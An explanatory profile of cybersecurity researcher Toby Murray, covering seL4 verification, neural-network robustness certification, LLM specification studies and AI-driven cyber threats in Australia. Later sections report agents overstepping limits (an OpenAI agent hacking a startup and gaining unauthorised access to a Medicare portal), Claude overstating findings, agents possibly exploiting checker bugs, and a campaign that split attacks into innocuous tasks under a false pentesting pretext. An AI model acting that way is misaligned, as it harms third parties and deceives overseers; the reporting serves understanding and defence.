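# Toby Murray on AI Security, Software Verification and Australian AI Policy

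## Who Toby Murray is and what it means to prove software secure

Toby Murray is Professor of Cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne and Director of the Defence Science Institute, which promotes collaboration on defence research in Victoria and Tasmania. His main subject is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. He helped prove security properties of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. He now also studies neural networks and language models, and he writes for the general public about AI, cyber attacks and regulation.

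Murray studied computer science at the University of Adelaide and, according to his Startup Daily biography, worked from 2002 to 2006 for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, the Australian government's defence research agency. He then went to Oxford for a doctorate. On his Oxford page from that time, he gave two reasons why modern software is insecure. It has bugs that attackers can exploit, and it runs with too much authority, so an attacker who takes over one program can do everything that program was allowed to do. His thesis was about capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name one object and carry specific rights over it. seL4 also uses capabilities to control access. In 2010 he joined National ICT Australia (NICTA), a government-funded research organisation, and the University of New South Wales. There he led the work on information flow in seL4, according to Trustworthy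 Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Oxford awarded his doctorate in 2011, and he moved to Melbourne in May 2016.

Murray's University of Melbourne profile lists the 2021 Eureka Prize for Outstanding Science in Safeguarding Australia and the Association for Computing Machinery's 2022 Software System Award. It also lists a Victorian government contract for the Defence Science Institute from 2026 to 2028. He declares that he receives research funding from Google and that the Commonwealth and Victorian governments fund the institute. Both interests are relevant to his writing about AI policy because Google develops AI and governments regulate it.

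### Testing and proof

A test runs a program on one input and checks the answer. A function that returns the larger of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

A proof avoids checking every input one by one. It starts from a specification, the exact statement of what the function must do. Here, the result must equal one of the two inputs and be no smaller than either. The proof also needs a model, a mathematical description of how the program behaves. If the code is "if a > b, return a; otherwise return b", every pair of numbers falls into one of two cases. When a is larger than b, the result is a, which is one of the inputs and no smaller than the other. When a is not larger than b, the result is b, and the same holds.

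The result is only as good as the specification. If the specification had required only that the answer be no smaller than either input, a function that always returned the largest 32-bit number would have passed.

Proofs about real software run to thousands of steps, more than a person can reliably check. Researchers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, in which a small trusted core checks every derivation.

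### Information flow security

Confidentiality needs a different kind of specification, because no single run of a program shows whether it leaks. If a program prints 0, whether that reveals the secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different. The definition therefore compares two runs with different secrets.

Two states s and t look the same to an observer, written s ~ t, when everything the observer can read has the same value in both. A system has information flow security if, for any two reachable states s and t, s ~ t implies s′ ~ t′, where s′ and t′ are any states that can follow s and t in one step. So if two starting states look the same to the observer, the states after each step do too, and what the observer sees is equally compatible with any other value of the secret.

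Here is a program that breaks the rule. The observer can read y but not the secret, which is either 0 or 1.

```
1  y := 0
2  if secret = 1 then
3      y := 1
```

One run starts with the secret at 0 and another with the secret at 1, and y holds 7 in both, so the starting states look the same. After line 1, y is 0 in both runs, and they still look the same. With lines 2 and 3 treated as one step, the first run skips the assignment and ends with y at 0, while the second ends with y at 1. The program fails the definition because the branch leaks the secret, even though no line copies the secret into y.

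A small change moves the leak somewhere else:

```
1  y := 0
2  if secret = 1 then
3      do y := 0 a million times
```

After line 1, y stays at 0 throughout both runs. If the state consists only of y and the secret, this program satisfies the definition, but an observer who times the two runs can tell them apart. If the state also includes a clock that the observer can read, the final states differ and the same program fails. Only the description of what an attacker can observe has changed. Security researchers say that information leaks through a storage channel when it passes through stored values, and through a timing channel when it passes through running time.

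### The seL4 proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides which program may use which memory. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps that part as small as possible. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, which presents, to their knowledge, the first complete machine-checked proof of information flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that implement seL4. Earlier work on comparable systems did not cover the code. For the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, for example, the proof covers a detailed model that engineers wrote by hand, and a careful informal argument connects the model to the program, so a programming error could go undetected.

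The proof concerns a computer on which seL4 divides programs and their memory into partitions, under a policy that sets which partitions may send information to which others. The attacker controls all the software that runs after the system has started, knows the code and configuration of the whole machine, and lacks only the contents of the partitions that the policy keeps secret.

The definition must allow for the flows that the policy permits. It compares two starting states that look the same to an observing partition p and agree on the private data of the scheduler, which decides what runs next. If the partition now running may send to p, the two states must also agree on that partition's contents. After the next step, the states must still look the same to p. Anything new that p learns therefore comes from the scheduler or from a partition that may send to it.

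Murray and colleagues proved information flow security for an abstract specification much simpler than the C code, then applied the result to the code. This relied on an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, that the specification allows everything the C code can do. They estimated that this took about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code directly. However, where a specification leaves a choice open, the code can base that choice on a secret and still conform. The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a user could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

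The work turned up leaks that surprised people who had known the kernel for years. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own capability might detect whether another partition still held one. The kernel's delivery of interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor, also failed to isolate partitions from each other. In both cases the team restricted how people may configure the kernel and did not change its code. Whoever sets up the system must place a spare copy of each boundary-crossing capability where no partition can reach it. They must also keep all interrupts except the timer off, so device drivers have to check repeatedly whether their devices need attention.

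Besides these restrictions, and a starting configuration that matches the policy, the theorem rests on things that the team took as given:

- The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly.
- The kernel's 450 lines of assembly code and its boot code do what they should.
- The hardware behaves as the model describes, and devices cannot read or write memory without going through the processor.

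*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later overview that Murray wrote with Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, which is relevant to the first item.

The theorem does not cover timing channels, and Murray and colleagues wrote that seL4 certainly had some. A partition could overrun its time slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ended. Partitions also shared the processor's caches, the fast memory that holds recently used data, so one partition's activity could change how quickly another ran. The known remedies reduced performance, and the team held that the right trade-off depends on where the system will run. Murray's later papers with the seL4 group include measurements of timing channels (2014) and a formal account of how operating systems can prevent them (2023).

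The 2013 paper also warned of a subtler leak that the proof might miss. If a processor had extra registers that the kernel never read and failed to clear when switching between partitions, one partition could leave a message there for the next. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel in seL4, on the processor type for which the team had verified it, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) recount in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*. ARM processors keep a marker that shows whether a program's attempt to update a memory location without interference has succeeded. The kernel did not clear the marker, so one thread could use it to signal to another. The theorem remained true of the model, which did not include the marker.

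### What a proof tells a user

Murray and van Oorschot build their 2018 argument on that distinction. They define a proof as a mechanised, logically sound argument about a formal model of a system. A claim that a deployed machine withstands attack is about the physical world, so it needs support from observation. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Models of computers usually assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. A successful row-hammer attack on verified software would compromise the user without invalidating the theorem.

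Most people miss this when they hear the word "proof". Murray and van Oorschot distinguish security against all possible attacks, which non-experts tend to think a proof guarantees, from security against an attacker with specified powers, which is what a theorem establishes. In February 2018 a Google search returned more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" and "bug free". Experts struggle too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot he had needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which matters most when something goes wrong.

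Their less familiar point is that engineers change the code or restrict how people may use the system to make a proof succeed, and those changes need not be the ones that stop real attacks. Some may only make the system slower or less convenient. Others may do harm. For example, the scheduler that the team added to seL4 to close storage channels might have opened timing channels. In another case, two cryptographers added a message to the WireGuard network protocol so that they could prove it secure by standard techniques, but the proof does not show whether the original, faster protocol was unsafe.

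Proofs are also brittle. The seL4 theorem assumes that device interrupts are off, so a user who needs interrupts, and cares only about keeping memory separate, gets no assurance from it. A weaker theorem that covers this case may well be provable, but nobody had proved one when Murray and van Oorschot wrote. They expect a proof to keep some value when one of its many assumptions fails, but know of no way to measure how much. They also use thought experiments to diagram how the changes made for a proof could overlap with the changes that stop attacks. The diagrams establish that the two can differ, but not how often they do.

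Murray and van Oorschot still see value in proofs, because a proof lets a security evaluator set aside thousands of lines of code and concentrate on whether the assumptions hold. Fuzzing, by contrast, runs a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. It gives assurance only if the program, once in use, never reaches a state that it didn't reach during testing, which they consider extremely unlikely for any sizeable program. They base this estimate only on intuition, but the example of the two 32-bit numbers suggests why it is plausible.

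They also value the work of proving itself, because it forces people to examine every part of a system and can expose flaws long before the proof is complete. After Lyons's discovery, researchers used proof in this way, working through a detailed model of the ARM processor to check whether the kernel had missed any other state of the same kind.

### The CrowdStrike commentary

Murray's best-known public comments before his writing on AI were about the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. An automatic update triggered a bug in Falcon, the company's program that monitors computers for signs of attack, and 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. In his first article on the outage, *What is CrowdStrike Falcon and what does it do?*, Murray urged makers of such highly privileged software to take great care with automatic updates. He declared no funding from any organisation that stood to benefit from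 the article.

In an interview with Pursuit (2024), the University of Melbourne's magazine, Murray and his colleague Suelette Dreyfus said that vendors should test updates on many configurations and release them to a small fraction of computers first. They thought CrowdStrike's plan was insufficient because it left Falcon tightly bound to the core of Windows. In *CrowdStrike crash showed us how invasive cyber security software is*, Murray (2024) also wanted security tools to run separately from that core and to collect data in ways that protect users' privacy. He did not propose abandoning these tools, because he thought that would help criminals. In the long term, he wanted people to depend on them less and put more effort into building software that is reliable and secure in the first place.

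## Proofs about neural networks and the reliability of generative AI

Murray and his colleagues could specify what seL4 must never do, because memory, partitions and permitted flows all have exact descriptions. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a language model that should "behave well". It would have to define a truthful and harmless answer to every possible request, precisely enough for a computer to check. Even a network that reads handwritten digits has the same problem, since no formula defines which images show a 7.

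Researchers can still prove narrower properties. One is robustness, which means that changes to an input, up to a stated small size, do not change the network's answer. Robustness only requires these answers to match each other, so a robust network can still misidentify an image. Researchers can also prove properties of the software an AI writes without proving anything about the AI itself.

### A verified robustness certifier

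An image classifier takes a list of numbers, here the brightness of each pixel from 0 to 1, scores every possible class, and answers with the highest-scoring one. The answer for an input v is robust at distance ε if the network gives the same answer for every input u with ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε, where ‖v − u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. An attack can disprove robustness by finding an input within that distance that gets a different answer, but, like a test, it cannot prove that no such input exists.

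In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) adapted a method by Klas Leino and colleagues. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes L, an upper limit on how much the gap between their scores can change per unit of distance. It certifies an answer at distance ε if the top score leads every other score by more than L × ε.

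Suppose the top score leads a rival by 2.0 and L for that pair is 4. Moving the input by 0.3 can shrink the lead by at most 1.2, so at least 0.8 remains. The top score stays ahead at any distance below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the limit allows a tie, so the program does not certify the answer. It repeats the check for every rival, and the runner-up is not always the one that limits the certified distance most. A rival that trails by 3.0 but has an L of 10 might catch up at a distance of 0.3, and the whole answer would then be certified only below that distance.

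The program calculates L from the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never increases that distance. The program multiplies the norms of all layers but the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final matrix. If two layers stretch distances by at most 2 and 1.6, and the rows differ by a vector of length 1.25, then L = 2 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 4. This assumes that every layer stretches the distance between inputs as much as it can, so the true safe distance is often larger.

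A program can only approximate an operator norm, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate unsafe. Leino's code used a method that approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, squaring its norm each time. After n rounds, the program takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's norm. It then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring. The result is never below the true norm of the original matrix, and more rounds bring it closer.

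The team proved the program correct in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. They showed that the computed limits are never too low and that, given valid limits, every answer the program certifies is robust at the stated distance. The proof covers the certifier's code and treats the network as data, so nobody has to repeat it for a new network or trust how that network was trained.

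The proof assumes some standard facts of linear algebra. It covers only dense networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, with ReLU and no bias terms (constants added at each layer). It also treats the network as calculating with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic adds no rounding error.

Verification mattered because Leino's unverified code had exploitable bugs. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant, which made it underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. The team took an ordinary digit-recognition network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. Leino's code then reported that the network was correct, and robust at a distance of 1.58, on 98.42% of 10,000 test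 images. The team found nearby images that changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the images the code had certified. Another bug made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal as robust at every distance.

The verified certifier gave these results on three sets of test images:

| Test images | Distance | Correct | Certified | Correct and certified | Time to compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
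| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

After that one-off computation, each check took about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, the certified share was only 1.72 percentage points below the share that survived the team's attacks, so the method missed few robust answers. But the distances are small. A distance of 0.3 lets all 784 pixels of a digit change by about 0.011 each, less than three of the 255 steps in brightness.

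A certificate shows that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a network that labelled every image "cat" would be robust at every distance. On CIFAR-10, the program certified 46.12% of answers, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct, so more than a fifth of the certified answers were wrong.

### What rounding does to the guarantee

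Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether the assumption about real numbers matters in practice. The certifier's limits are cautious, but they do not always leave enough room to absorb rounding errors. He found false certificates for all three networks, though only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none at the distances in the table.

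He then tested an attack by someone who controls the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. With real numbers, the two changes offset each other almost exactly, and L stays the same because it does not depend on bias terms. On a real computer, the large values produce large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

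His remedy is to require the top score to lead by more than L × ε plus upper bounds on how far rounding can shift the lead at the original input and at any input within ε. If rounding could shift the lead in the earlier example by 0.1 at each of the two inputs, the certified distance would fall from just under 0.5 to just under 0.45.

The new check rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. It only slightly reduces the share of answers both correct and certified on the two easier datasets, but on CIFAR-10 that share falls from 35.95% to 16.96%. Extra measurements before deployment bring it back to 27.52%. A faster way of computing the norms cut the one-off work for CIFAR-10 from hours to about 20 seconds. With 16-bit numbers, which are less precise, the method certifies nothing.

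This work improves the model of the network but gives less assurance about the certifier's code. Murray proved the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program he ran is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He checked it against the verified 2025 certifier and audited the new parts, but left a fully verified version to future work.

Neither paper deals with language models. Other researchers have applied this kind of certification to networks with billions of parameters, so size alone may not be the obstacle. It is harder to say which changes to a text should leave the answer unchanged, because even a small edit, such as adding the word "not", should change many answers.

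### Language models and the meaning of programs

Murray has also studied whether language models can write specifications. For *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) gave 14 models short Java programs from a set of 700 and asked for specifications in the Java Modeling Language, a formal notation. One program adds 2 to a number `num`, `t` times. A good specification requires that `t` is not negative and that the total fits in a 32-bit integer, and states that the result equals `num + 2*t`. It also needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that the running total at the start of pass `i` equals `num + 2*(i-1)`. A verifier cannot run the loop for every possible `t`, so it uses the invariant to cover them all.

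The OpenJML verifier checked whether each program satisfied its specification. A specification can pass this check and still be very weak, for example if it requires only that the function return a number. The team therefore deliberately introduced faults into the programs and counted how many faulty versions violated the specification.

When the models received only instructions, the best success rate was 11.2%, from GPT-4o. With worked examples and a prompt that broke the task into steps, DeepSeek-V3 reached 16.6%. OpenJML rejected 56.8% of DeepSeek-V3's specifications and reached no verdict on the others that did not pass. On programs with loops, success rates stayed below 10%. The specifications that passed were fairly thorough, and those from the strongest models caught roughly 78% to 91% of the faulty versions.

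These failure rates overstate how badly the models misunderstood the programs. Syntax errors were the most common failure, and some models wrote ordinary comments instead of formal statements. Others used operators such as sums, which OpenJML does not support for this kind of reasoning. But nearly 30% of failures were closer to errors of reasoning: wrong promises, faulty loop invariants and missed limits on arithmetic. When the team gave the models the errors and advice on fixing them, the success rate rose from about 16% to 20%.

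The team also rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables. When a model had produced a verifiable specification for the original program, it failed on 27.2% to 39.2% of the rewritten versions, depending on the model. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns than on meaning. The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Overall success fell much less, from 9.3% to 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3, so some rewrites must have turned failures into successes. The models' output was also partly random, which could account for some of the changes.

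A study of automatic bug fixing that Murray co-wrote gives another reason for caution about such tests. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, published in a journal in 2025, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge whether more than a thousand rewrites of code were natural. The developers considered only about 60% natural. An unnatural rewrite might rename a variable from `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. Even natural rewrites changed the repair systems' output for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, sometimes for the better.

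### AI-written proofs and the specification problem

Those results are for models from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at formal proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

Larger projects followed in late 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers used the company's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

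In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code, so the result, unlike seL4's 2013 proof, does not depend on a compiler translating the program correctly. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging and not the whole Signal library.

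People can use an AI prover without trusting it. Finding a proof may take thousands of wrong guesses, but the proof assistant rejects every false step, so a wrong guess wastes only time. The robustness certifier works in a similar way, since people verify only the small program that checks the network's answers, not how the network was trained.

The checker must be sound, because an AI agent rewarded for passing it may learn to exploit its bugs. Many verification tools rely on solvers, large programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built small verified checkers for the solvers' answers, so that an agent could not pass because of a solver bug.

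No checker can determine whether a specification describes the right behaviour. If the specification leaves out a requirement, as in the example of the larger of two numbers, an AI can prove a useless program correct. A person has to notice the omission, and in a large project there is a lot to read. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code.

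The problem remains when AI also writes the specification. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of large systems often omit important behaviour and include states that the system never reaches. For well-known protocols, agents tend to follow the textbook rules even where the code deliberately departs from them. A specification inferred from existing code can also include the code's faults, which the verifier will then accept. Le-Cong and colleagues avoided this by checking their 700 programs first, but few software projects would have the resources to do this by hand.

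Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, make a similar point in *The proof is in the spec*. They consider AI-driven formalisation an excellent way to find bugs because it makes people's and models' assumptions explicit. But they think it does not yet establish whether code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications.

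Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the work on his 2026 paper, including to develop ideas, write the Rocq proofs and draft the text. He audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, which Rocq cannot judge. This suggests that he accepts proofs from an unreliable AI when a sound checker accepts them and an expert has read what they claim. His papers also suggest that he would want any guarantee about an AI system to specify an exact property and its assumptions. Both points are inferences, and he has made no known public statement on guarantees for language models.

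### Who will be able to check the work

If AI does more of the proving, people will still need the judgement to tell a good specification from a bad one. They have usually acquired that judgement by doing research. The central claim of a March 2026 article in The Conversation is its title, *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research – we can't let AI take that away*. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* supports that view by arguing that graduate students have never been only workers. Fields also use doctoral programmes to pass on their ways of working and interpreting evidence.

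The best reply is that apprentices can do different tasks and still learn judgement. In the University of Sydney's *Adapting HDR supervision practice at the speed of trust with generative AI*, supervisors and research students recall how earlier students learned their craft through slow transcription and manual coding of data. If those tasks mattered mainly for the judgement they built, supervisors could look for other ways to build it, such as having students find the errors in AI-written work.

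That may work for some skills, but a student cannot notice that a theorem leaves something out without knowing what it should include. Murray had more than fifteen years of experience with machine-checked proofs when he audited the ones AI wrote for him. His example shows how an expert can use these tools, but not how a beginner who relies on them from the start would become an expert.

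## How AI changes cyber attack and defence

An AI system that can prove a property of a program can also search for the places where the property fails, and attackers want to find those places as much as developers do. In June 2026 Murray wrote about this for The Conversation. He was responding to a joint warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. His argument runs as follows:

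1. AI makes vulnerabilities cheaper to find and to exploit.
2. The time between the discovery of a vulnerability and an attack that uses it therefore shrinks.
3. Organisations can no longer afford to patch slowly.
4. Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers.
5. Those tools protect an organisation very little if its basic security is weak.
6. New software should be secure by construction, so that whole classes of vulnerability cannot occur.

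Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old code with the new. An organisation is exposed from the day someone has a working exploit until it installs the patch. If it installs patches every 30 days, a new patch waits between 0 and 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, the organisation is never exposed. If they need 2 days, it is exposed for an average of 13 days per vulnerability. Weekly patching would cut that average to just under 2 days, and daily patching to zero.

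Fast patching cannot help when attackers find a flaw first. If they start using it 10 days before a patch exists, every organisation that runs the software is exposed for at least those 10 days. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day vulnerability. Secure construction does address this case, because it prevents flaws instead of fixing them afterwards. For example, a programming language that checks every memory access stops programs from reading or writing beyond their own data, which is a common source of exploits. Proofs like seL4's rule out more kinds of flaw, but they have been too expensive for most software.

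### The Five Eyes statement

In their statement of 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) told business leaders that they expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked organisations to do five things:

- Limit unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
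- Patch faster, including operational systems with long update cycles.
- Deal with legacy systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
- Test plans for responding to incidents, on the assumption that breaches will happen.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. They urged defenders to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software and spot unusual behaviour, but added that having the most tools would not bring success. That is close to Murray's point about weak basics. Australia's Department of Home Affairs had made a similar point in May, when it warned government bodies of a "vulnerability storm" but told them they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*.

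The agencies' five actions are all for organisations that run software. Most of these organisations did not write the software and cannot change how it was built. The agencies did say that "secure-by-design" must become standard practice, but they did not define the term or give software makers any steps to follow. Murray instead emphasises software that is secure by construction, a stricter requirement that applies to the people who write it.

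The statement contains no data. It is good evidence of what six senior officials believed in June 2026, but the claim that attacks are getting faster needs other support.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Murray had written about AI-run attacks before, in a November 2025 article for The Conversation about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic described how a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

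The group had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at rates no human could match. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

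That percentage measures effort rather than control. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack, and approved which data to steal. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs for testing security, and Anthropic saw the novelty in how the framework coordinated them.

Murray doubted the reliability of AI agents, and Anthropic's own account gave grounds for this. Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The rest of the account also needs to be read with care, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it sells Claude for defence. It named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could check.

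Later events have weakened the doubt about reliability. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test reached the open web and hacked a startup by itself, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of experts' comments on the incident. This shows that an agent can complete an intrusion without anyone directing it, though not how often agents fail. Use by attackers also seems to have spread. Malpedia, an index of malware and threat reports, links Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 to 37 separately labelled groups, compared with one for the 2025 report. The labels do not show what each group did or how well its agents performed, and some of the increase may come from Anthropic searching more thoroughly.

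An unreliable agent may also be less of a handicap to an attacker than it first appears. An attacker can check each guess, as someone using an AI prover can, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. Wrong guesses are riskier for the attacker, though, because a burst of failed attempts can alert the defender if someone is monitoring the system.

### Murray's research on AI for defence

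Some of Murray's own research aims to help defenders, including work that uses language models to write harnesses for fuzzing, or testing with generated inputs. A fuzzer cannot test a software library directly, because a library is a collection of functions that other programs call. To fuzz a library that opens image files, someone has to write a harness, a small program that takes the fuzzer's random bytes, passes them to the library as though they were an image, and cleans up afterwards. A harness that calls the functions in the wrong order may crash because of its own bug and raise a false alarm, while one that calls too few functions leaves most of the library untested.

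Writing good harnesses takes experts a lot of time, which limits how much software people fuzz. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) describes an early attempt by Zhang and colleagues to have language models write them. They gave the models 86 harness-writing problems from 30 popular C projects and evaluated 189,628 generated harnesses. Better prompts and repeated rounds of correction made the models considerably more accurate.

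This work supports Murray's claim that defenders can use the same tools, because developers can fuzz their code before they release it. But an attacker can run the same harness on any open-source library, so the advantage goes to whoever runs it first. Like any testing, fuzzing can miss flaws, so it can help developers repair existing software faster but does not make that software secure by construction.

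Murray has also worked on a project about teams of people and bots, which began in 2021 when seven Australian and American universities won a grant, as described in Macquarie University's *US-Australia research partnership to enable AI bot and human teamwork* (2021). Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was the principal investigator, and Murray's Melbourne colleague Benjamin Rubinstein led the Australian side, according to Penn State's *building better human bot cybersecurity teams*. The bots were machine-learning systems that filter information so that human analysts can concentrate on harder decisions. Carnegie Mellon University, another member, listed the project's questions: how to build trust within a team, how to focus bots on security tasks, how to combine human and bot knowledge to reach a decision, and how to coordinate people and bots against an adversary who adapts.

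The last question relates to Murray's work on robustness. If a small, deliberate change to an input can alter a classifier's answer, an attacker may be able to hide an intrusion from the bot that is supposed to flag it. An analyst who trusts the bot too much will miss it too. The project predates agents like Claude Code, but knowing when to trust a bot has become more pressing now that bots can take actions as well as classify data.

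### What the Australian figures show

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, published its yearly threat report in October 2026. In the foreword, Defence Minister Richard Marles called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year". The figures, which cover the year to June 2026, give that only partial support. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives the main ones:

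| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents ASD responded to | 1,253 | 1,524 |
| Targeting federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 |
| Targeting states, research, large organisations or supply chains | 352 | 383 |
| Targeting national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 |

None of the 1,524 incidents cut off an essential system, and ASD classed 40 as extensive. The number of cybercrime reports from the public, about 82,000, hardly changed.

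ASD thought the rise in incidents probably reflected greater awareness and more reporting (Alexander Martin, 2026, *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). It also sent out more than 4,400 warnings, almost 80% more than the year before, which helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. Total incidents rose by 271, so better detection could explain a large part of the rise, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many incidents the warnings helped identify the year before.

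The evidence that AI speeds up exploitation is mixed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote that defenders once had months to patch and now have days or even hours. A later ASD alert, *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, adds that publicly reported vulnerabilities rose by 30% over the year and that attackers exploited an unspecified number of them within 48 hours of a patch or advice becoming available. Martin pointed out that the threat report had no data directly linking AI to faster exploitation, and that ASD acknowledged AI had "not introduced new cyber threats".

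That acknowledgement supports Murray's case for the basics. If AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, familiar defences should still work against them, as long as people apply them in time. In one case from the report, evidence from several victims of the Akira ransomware group led ASD in August 2025 to a known vulnerability in SonicWall network devices. ASD found almost 1,000 devices that might be vulnerable and about 40 Australian organisations at risk, many of them running critical infrastructure. Attacks fell after ASD published an alert. Patching would not have helped in another case, in which callers posed as a Melbourne bank employee and talked the bank's help desk into giving them colleagues' names, job titles and phone numbers.

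There is firmer evidence that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find. When the threat report came out, governments and companies were rushing to repair critical flaws in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026) attributes the discovery of these flaws to a powerful OpenAI model.

### The Medicare portal

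The most discussed Australian incident of 2026 began in June, when OpenAI's research team asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent tried several ways of getting the information and gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics, where it reached both public and non-public files. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, not patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that investigators had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information.

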